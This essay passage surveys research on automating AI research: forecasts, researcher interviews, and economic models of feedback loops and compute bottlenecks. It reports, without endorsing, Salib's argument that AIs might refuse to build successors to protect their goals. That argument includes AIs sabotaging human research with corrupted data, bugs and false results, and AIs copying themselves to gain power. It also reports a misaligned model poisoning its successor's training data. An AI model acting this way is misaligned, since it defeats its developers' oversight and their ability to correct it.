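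The gains might instead compound while people remain in charge of research. AI would do most of AI development, while people would set directions and judge results. Favaro and Clark imagine companies of 100 people that do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They think the evidence points to this scenario, although some work would still have to wait for people. Each system would help produce a more capable successor, to which the threat models for fixed systems would also apply.

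In the third future, AI systems design and build their successors themselves. People would mostly oversee and check the work, and the pace of progress would depend on computing power and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. Favaro and Clark are especially unsure about alignment here. The models might solve alignment, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Or their faults might grow from one generation to the next until people lost control.

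Outsiders may find it hard to tell the second future from the third. A company could require human approval for every important decision, but this would provide little protection if the staff no longer understood the proposals well enough to reject any. Pachocki says the core challenge is to automate AI research while keeping people part of the process, and he doubts that any company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

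In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) also forecasts a more than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. A system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" would meet his condition. Companies might keep their researchers anyway, so the forecast could come true without a sudden change in how models get built.

### What AI researchers expect

The views of AI company staff may not be typical of AI researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees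 raised the concern that automation would make other AI risks worse in 18 interviews, and that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it in 17.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

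The disagreement could come from differences in knowledge or incentives. Company researchers see new models before anyone else, and one said that past objections had "just turned out to be false". But companies need investors, which gives them a reason to make bold predictions, and people who believe those predictions are more likely to work there. Academics have incentives too. Some feared that colleagues would think them cranks for raising the subject.

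The sample is too small and selective to be representative. Field and colleagues sought people who had published or thought about the subject, and only about one in seven of the 182 they invited took part. They counted any AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which covers much of what companies already use. The interviews also predate the advances of 2026.

Many participants expected companies to keep their best research models private, because releasing them would help competitors and use up scarce chips. The paper's abstract puts the number at 17 of 25, but its results section counts only ten of the 20 people who gave a clear answer. Of the other ten, six gave mixed answers and four expected public release. If companies do keep these models private, outsiders will have less chance to intervene between generations, because they may not know that a new generation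 exists.

### Would a capable AI refuse to build its successor?

In a paper that Lawfare first published in May 2024, Salib argues that a capable AI might not help build a more capable one. People fear that an AI much more capable than they are could have different goals and push them aside, and an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor. Salib says his talk of fears and wants can be read as metaphor, since the argument only needs AI systems to act as if they had them.

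He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to do the same. If training rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal and the stronger one will win. Having both systems share exactly the same reward doesn't solve the problem, because a system can learn a goal that differs from what its training rewarded. The first AI may have come to value bending metal because bending earned rewards. If its successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting, the successor is a dangerous failure by the first AI's standards.

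Researchers have observed this kind of mistake. In one experiment, they rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in an environment with more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

The first AI can't simply copy its real goals into the successor, because nobody knows how to read them from its weights. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as for people.

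The outcome then depends on the order in which AI systems become able to recognise the risk, improve AI, and align the result. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks the one just given is by far the most likely. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be the easy part, he adds, people would probably solve it soon too.

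AIs that don't want to build stronger successors may be unable to prevent it, because developers can order them to do the work or, as Salib concedes, use narrow tools that don't understand their own situation. GPT-4 could already explain the argument for AI risk, and much more capable models now write most of Anthropic's code. Perhaps these models have no lasting goals to protect, or their goals don't affect their work. Salib's prediction could still be right, since it concerns systems that match an average person at every kind of mental work. But developers could retrain a model that refused, or replace it with one that didn't.

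Salib suggests that reluctant AIs might cooperate to hold human researchers back by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. They would have an added reason to do so because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Such sabotage might delay a stronger system, but it would be poor protection, because AIs that could secretly control the direction of human research would already have taken some power from people.

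An AI could also become more effective in ways that don't put its goals at much risk. For example, it could run on faster chips without changing its weights. Salib accepts that this is relatively safe for the AI, but he thinks that a system running much faster might develop new priorities. It might also need a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He worries more about copies, since even identical ones can become rivals, but an AI might limit that danger by deleting each copy when its task is done. An AI reluctant to risk its goals could therefore still gain a lot of power by running faster and copying itself.

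Some critics argue that simple goals may be easier to pass on than complicated ones. An AI that wants only paper clips might find it easier to check its successor than one with something like human values. If so, the restraint Salib describes would apply to the AIs that people most want to have, but not to the dangerous ones. Salib would presumably reply that a simple reward doesn't guarantee a simple learned goal, or one that the AI can read. That is a good answer for systems like today's, but not for a future design that stores its goals explicitly.

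An AI also has less reason to be cautious if it expects to be replaced anyway. Suppose a model expects its developer to replace it within six months with a model that has different goals. Building its own successor, with a 30% chance of sharing its goals, might then look better than doing nothing. Salib's argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI left to itself would rush to improve, but much less reason to expect that AI companies will lack AIs willing to help them build stronger models.

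### How a flaw passes to the next model

A model can influence its successor without trying to. OpenAI's models, for example, developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI trained that personality, it had unintentionally given especially high rewards for metaphors with creatures in them.

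The habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. It removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The new model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to curb the habit.

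A more serious flaw could spread in the same way. A model that grades its successor's behaviour may also reward its own kinds of mistakes, and if it helps to write the tests, they may miss those mistakes. A misaligned model might even deliberately poison the data used to train later models, a route that Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers. Such sabotage would be difficult in a way that accidental inheritance is not, because the model would face the problem Salib describes of getting another system to share its goals.

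Inherited flaws can become more or less common with each generation of models. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. After five generations, the rate would be one in 320,000 if each new model did it half as often as the last, and about one in 1,300 if each did it one and a half times as often. Filtering the training data and using unrelated models as graders should lower the rate, while an unnoticed fault in the reward may raise it each time.

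The goblins were easy to catch because users could see them and a program could count them. A tendency to hide mistakes, or to behave well only during tests, would be much harder to find. Even with the goblins, people found the cause one generation too late, and a company that starts new models more often will have less time to look.

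## When AI-assisted research becomes self-sustaining

AI can speed up research without causing progress to keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating with the same staff and chips, each improvement has to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner, even though it is usually harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two of these researchers. Suppose the next doubling requires six papers, and the one after that requires 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Efficiency keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

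Now suppose that the later doublings take only three papers and then four and a half. Two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and the doubling after that takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so if the pattern never broke, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but doublings speed up only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each one.

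### The condition for acceleration

That example leaves out human researchers, and its AI becomes cheaper to run but never more capable. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers today's mix of people and AI. They start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which researchers build on existing technology and past progress can make further improvement easier or harder.

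AI adds a loop to this model. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI system from the same training computation, and that system adds to the research effort that improves the algorithms again. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. The loop has three links:

- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It is lower if ideas quickly get harder to find.
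- The effort gained from capability is how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort, which combines the work of people, the work of AI and the computing power for experiments.
- The capability gained from efficiency is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve and its training computation stays the same.

Progress accelerates by itself only if

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1.

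If the product is 1.2, a 1% rise in efficiency leads to a further 1.2% rise, which leads to a still larger one. If it is 0.8, each rise is smaller than the last, and progress slows unless people supply more staff or chips.

### Putting numbers into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. One estimate from 2024 is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional inference, in which an explosion looks possible if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

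Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Across past models, doubling the training computation has added about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same amount.

They have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort a more capable system adds, so they calculate how much it would have to add. Calling that unknown quantity *e*, the condition becomes

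1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, or *e* > 0.15.

So to meet the condition, one extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounding (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). The product of the three links is then 0.56, well below 1.

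A loop of that strength would still amplify the effect of hiring and investment. Suppose a company permanently increases its research effort by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 1%, and the better AI adds 0.56% to research effort, which leads to a further 0.32%, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.3%. If the product were 0.9, the total gain would be 10%, and progress would still not be self-sustaining.

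### How one changed estimate reverses the answer

The estimate that efficiency triples each year may be too low. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who co-wrote the 2024 study behind it, now guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year once post-training (the training that follows text prediction) is included. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Cunningham and colleagues list his estimate but do not use it in their calibration.

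If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the return to research is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1 instead of 1. The product rises from 0.56 to about 1.2, which meets the condition. The table shows the same calculation for other values. The column for twofold uplift is included because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Product with twofold uplift | Product with fourfold uplift |
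|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6 times | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With fourfold uplift, the product reaches 1 when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. One study Ho lists has a main estimate of sixfold, with an uncertainty range of twofold to fiftyfold. So the available data can't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

A product of 1.2 is also weak evidence that acceleration has begun, because research effort may have grown faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort and efficiency have both grown tenfold a year, the return falls back to 1 and the product to 0.56. A fair estimate would need both growth rates from the same companies over the same period, which the companies have not published.

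### What the calibration assumes

Besides the growth rates, the calibration depends on several assumptions:

- Efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily enough for their ratio to reveal the return to research.
- Extra effort from AI runs into the same diminishing returns as extra effort from people.
- Better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in training computation would.
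- The index will keep rising in a straight line each time computation doubles.
- AI gave engineers no benefit in February 2025, and the later uplift applies to research as a whole, even though labour is only one of its inputs and may be a poor substitute for computing power.
- Each of the 16 points added the same percentage to research effort.

The points are unlikely to produce equal gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth 0.17, which is above the threshold even if efficiency only triples each year. The current value can therefore pass 0.15 some time before the average over the past does.

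The assumption about better algorithms probably makes the product too high. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer with an older design. At a small scale, the transformer needed about a sixth of the computation the older design needed for the same result, but with 30 times as much computation, it needed only a twenty-sixth. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from running a few good designs on more and more chips, and that part would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. Mainly for this reason, Ho now thinks a software-only explosion is less likely than he did before, though still possible.

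In a partial reply, Cunningham and colleagues say that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI systems might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how much such methods could achieve.

METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note on the paper by two of its authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain link, it says, is the extent to which more capable models speed up progress in algorithms. It lists many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but finds none of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

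### When AI also pays for chips

The calibration leaves out economic loops, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in a fuller model but do not calibrate them, partly because they expect the loops to work more slowly. Since the loops add to one another, progress could become self-sustaining even if the software loop is too weak by itself.

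In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. The infinity comes from the equations, but the result shows how much modest automation elsewhere could add. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration without the others: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop has the lowest odds but could run fastest because it doesn't require building factories.

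### Growth spurts

Acceleration could start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce temporary growth spurts.

Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that stage cuts the total computation by 25%. Making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5%, and no improvement to that stage can cut it by more than 50%. While that stage still uses much of the computation, progress may meet the condition for acceleration, but it will then slow to a stop unless AI learns to improve the other stage too.

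A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already close to perfect. If the low-level code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, ideal code could at most double the model's speed.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment at METR that fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which many programmers compete. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more for about $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents' results come from a single run on a task that people had already worked on heavily, so they are weak evidence about newer problems where easy improvements remain.

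A spurt in AI progress could still be dangerous. If it produced a model good enough to be used in a serious attack, the model would remain just as capable after the spurt ended.

### Acceleration in only some abilities

For the loop to keep going, AI only has to get better at improving AI. It could do that without getting much better at anything else, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term.

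They reason that AI learns fastest where a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a faster algorithm. But real abilities overlap, so an acceleration would probably also include much of mathematics and programming. Progress could spread further if a narrow system discovered, say, a way for models to learn a new job from a few examples.

This distinction affects some threat models more than others. A computer can test whether an attack on software works, so cyberattacks are likely to be among the first dangers to grow in a narrow acceleration. An AI takeover would also require deceiving people for months and eventually running factories, skills that are much harder to practise against an automatic test. Broad abilities could therefore fall behind even if the product of the three links stayed above 1 for years.

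### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how a disease spreads. If each case causes more than one new case, the outbreak grows. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the idea to improvements in AI. His reproduction number is

(research productivity gained from better AI × share of the gain that reaches the next model) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder.

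Part of a gain may never reach the next model, for instance because an idea fails at full scale or nobody has time to check it. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if Burtsev's number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. When capability is defined as the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, this number equals the product of the three links above.

Fast progress doesn't prove that the reproduction number is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that hires more researchers and buys more chips will advance faster, but it will also use up the easy ideas faster, and its reproduction number won't change. The company's progress may look explosive even though it depends entirely on more investment.

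Self-amplification does not require fast progress either. If each cycle multiplies an improvement by 1.05, a 1% improvement grows to only 1.6% over ten cycles, or five years at six months per cycle. Few people would notice such a slow effect among the ordinary ups and downs of research. The steepness of a benchmark chart is therefore poor evidence for or against self-amplification. Burtsev recommends measuring how much each gain in research ability adds to the next, over several cycles.

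Burtsev also simulates some cases, using invented values for the strength of the feedback. Without any feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and a strongly superhuman system 72 years later. With weak feedback that never brings the reproduction number up to 1, the wait for human-level AI falls only to 21 years, but the gap between the two falls to 53. In his most extreme case, human-level AI takes four and a half years and the superhuman system less than six months more. The dates are only illustrative, because he based the starting pace on expert surveys that use different definitions and are very uncertain. But the simulations show how feedback could greatly shorten the time between human-level and strongly superhuman AI, even if it hardly affects when human-level AI arrives.

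In all these simulations the reproduction number eventually falls, because progress gets harder as AI nears the limits of a given approach. A major discovery could raise those limits and start another period of amplification.

Several companies might also cross the threshold together when none of them could alone. Suppose an improvement at one of three similar companies leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, 0.25 at each of the other two. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more across the industry, so improvements grow even though each company generates only 0.6 internally. A regulator who checked the companies one at a time could miss this.

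### How cycle length limits speed

An improvement can't help build the next model until someone has tested it and trained it into a model that researchers can use. Burtsev shows that this delay limits the speed of amplification, however much research a company can do. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 (1.5²) a year. If the cycle takes three months, the limit is about 5 (1.5⁴).

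*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that capability can't become infinite, as it does in some models, if every cycle takes at least some minimum time. Only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but to reach infinity the cycles would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough, which the paper considers very unlikely. It describes a more plausible path in which growth speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, settles at a fast but steady rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

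Training takes up a large part of the cycle, as much as months for the most powerful models. Forethought points out that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a two-month training run could take 20 days and still use ten times as much effective computation. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

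A minimum cycle length rules out infinite growth, but this offers little reassurance because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also gives a reason to be careful with measurements like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose. A value above 1 today is some evidence that an explosion is coming, but the outcome depends on how the value changes as AI improves and on how short the cycles can get.

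### Forecasts for fully automated research

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also estimates how fast AI would progress if AI research no longer needed people. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

In these forecasts, a year of progress means the average yearly advance of recent years, from chips and software together. Forethought attributes half of that advance to software and assumes that the number of chips stays fixed, so three years of progress would require six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, AI took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first version of ChatGPT.

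Full automation means that an AI company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much mental work. The forecasts cover the period after a company starts to use such systems and do not include an estimate of when that will be.

Whether progress would then accelerate depends on how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. As in the example of the AI that writes papers, progress speeds up if the answer is more than one. Forethought started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it five times:

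1. It doubled the figure to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce more capable AI.
2. It raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run.
3. It lowered it to 3, because the computing power available for experiments would stop growing.
4. It lowered it to 1.7, because past researchers could look for new methods each time larger computers became available.
5. It lowered it to 1.2, because people would already have found many of the best ideas by 2030.

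The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Every adjustment involves a good deal of guesswork, and slightly larger reductions would have put the central estimate below 1. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

A figure of 1.2 for this scenario is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result of 0.56, because they estimated the feedback in a period when people still did much of the research. Once AI does all of it, every gain in AI can add directly to the research workforce. The feedback could therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration now but strong enough later, even if ideas get harder to find in the meantime.

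The 60% forecast also doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought's central assumption is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast as in recent years. Three years of progress in one year requires an average of only six times the recent rate, so it could happen even if progress were gradually slowing. In an example from Forethought's earlier paper, software first doubles in one month and each later doubling takes about 35% longer, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

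Ho is more doubtful, mainly because he expects a shortage of computing power to hold research back. He gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year, which would be five years of progress on Forethought's scale.

Forethought's forecasts also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or test whether they are safe. If progress were three times as fast as in recent years, a developer that stopped for a month to run tests would give up three months of progress at the old rate. Careful testing would therefore put a company further behind its rivals, just when each new model was most likely to have abilities that nobody had seen before.

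## How computing power and the order of experiments limit the pace

Full automation could give an AI company a vastly larger research staff without any more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, that would be 10,000 times as much labour. The estimate comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that models produced in one benchmark while working on AI research tasks for up to eight hours.

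Progress would almost certainly not become 10,000 times as fast, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and some tests can't begin until earlier ones have finished. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the final model as separate inputs, any of which could run short. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiments at the same time.

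### The compute objection

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train models to find out whether it works. Sceptics of a software-only explosion accept that millions of AI researchers could waste less computing power than people do. But they argue that once experiments were as efficient as possible, additional researchers would have no computing power left to test their ideas. If good ideas also kept getting harder to find, progress would slow down again.

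In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson restates this objection with a formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, each equal to 1 at today's level. α is the weight on computing power, and Davidson sets it at one half. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, no amount of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

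If computing power stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the formula reduces to 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers could then speed up software progress to at most 32 times today's pace.

This ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. The table also gives the speed for a workforce 10,000 times as large as today's.

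| ρ | Speed with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 100 | none |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used −0.4, from a study of US manufacturing, to argue that a software-only explosion would soon stall. Forethought estimates that making three years of AI progress in one year would require software to improve about six times as fast as it has recently. If ρ is −0.4, a company could not quite reach that speed with any number of AI researchers. If ρ is −0.1, it would need far fewer than 10,000 times as many researchers.

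### What four companies' spending shows

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer one from AI companies' spending. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If chips can easily replace staff, companies trying to keep costs down should have bought far more computing power per employee. If chips and staff are useful only in combination, that ratio should have changed much less.

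Whitfill and Wu report the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs replace each other easily when σ is above 1, while a σ below 1 means that ρ is negative and there is a ceiling. With a ceiling, software alone could produce an explosion only if better algorithms made further improvements easier to find, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

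Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58. When salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee, so an explosion looks possible. Their alternative model assumes that researchers can learn what works in the largest models only from tests of a similar size, so it replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

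The two models disagree because falling chip prices made computing cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. The largest AI systems grew so quickly that the cost of training something close to one rose faster than salaries. Companies also spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. In the basic model, this happened because they bought more computing as it got cheaper, while in the frontier-experiment model, it happened because the experiments they couldn't do without got more expensive.

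Both estimates rest on poor data, which affects the frontier-experiment model most. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if it did. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

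Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Those figures could probably do more to settle this argument than further work on the formula.

### Arguments for a weaker bottleneck

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, so they provide very little evidence about a 10,000-fold change. Most of them also cover short periods. Over the long run, economies behave as if ρ were close to zero, perhaps because people eventually invent methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Factories can take decades to make that adjustment, but AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in weeks.

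The manufacturing estimates also account for more workers but not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly notes that models in which AI only becomes cheaper to run may understate how fast progress could become, because they leave out gains in intelligence.

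Davidson also argues that chips matter only because they run experiments, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter. One that uses 1% of a company's chips will still use 1% after algorithms improve, because the company will also use the improvement to train a better frontier model. Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, since training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips.

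He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a chip shortage would hardly matter at first but could matter a great deal later. In the note, which Forethought describes as rough research, Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training computation could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho's estimate of 15% for a software gain of that size falls within this range, so the two differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments.

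The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection, to the formula's starting point. The ceiling is a multiple of today's speed, so it is meaningful only if today's mix of staff and chips is roughly balanced. Greenblatt imagines a world with all of today's chips but only one, rather slow, researcher. Someone there could set that researcher's labour at 1, choose a ρ of −0.4, and conclude that no number of geniuses could speed up AI progress more than about sixfold. Yet today's companies progress far more than six times as fast as one slow researcher would. By the same formula, a full research staff with only an abacus would conclude that modern chips could speed up their work at most about sixfold.

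Greenblatt estimated that computing power for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years to 2025, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If neither could replace the other, adding more of one of them should by now be nearly worthless. Davidson conceded that this counts against the simple formula, and noted that companies pay very high prices for both chips and top researchers, so neither can be useless today. He thought the objection was weaker against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. The argument therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

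### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can't reliably show the benefit of an algorithm whose advantage grows with size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer was such an algorithm. They started from an estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find where the savings came from.

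"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" reports experiments that removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Even with published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't test, such as better data, the paper accounts for a total saving of less than 100-fold at small scale.

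Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the main earlier design, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend holds up to the amounts of computation used for training in 2023, switching to transformers cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text, which also helps mainly at large scale, cuts it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the savings in computation that the team can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

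Algorithms can therefore seem to improve for years without any new discoveries. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year, using more computation each time. In one of the paper's examples, the transformer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM but doesn't change compared with a plainer transformer. If the company stopped adding computation, the 63% annual gain would stop. This effect is behind Ho's doubts about a software-only explosion.

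The finding also weakens Davidson's hope that AI researchers could manage with small experiments. An idea that looks mediocre in a small test, or even makes a small model worse, might prove as important as the transformer in large models, but researchers short of chips might never find out.

The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The original estimate is still 6.5 times larger than what their results can explain. Their results also exclude reinforcement learning and models that reason at length, and nobody has shown that recent gains from those methods depend on scale to the same extent.

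### How much research can happen at once

Research takes time even with plenty of chips. If a robot factory hired every engineer alive, its productivity would not double in the next ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. The economist Phil Trammell uses this example in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) to argue that most models of automated research leave out this limit on speed. The models include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still allow progress to reach any speed if there are enough researchers.

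Trammell adds a limit on how much research people or AIs can usefully do at the same time. In his model, effective research equals the research effort available or the amount that current tools and organisation can absorb, whichever is smaller. He calls the tools and organisation "parallelization technology". His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project.

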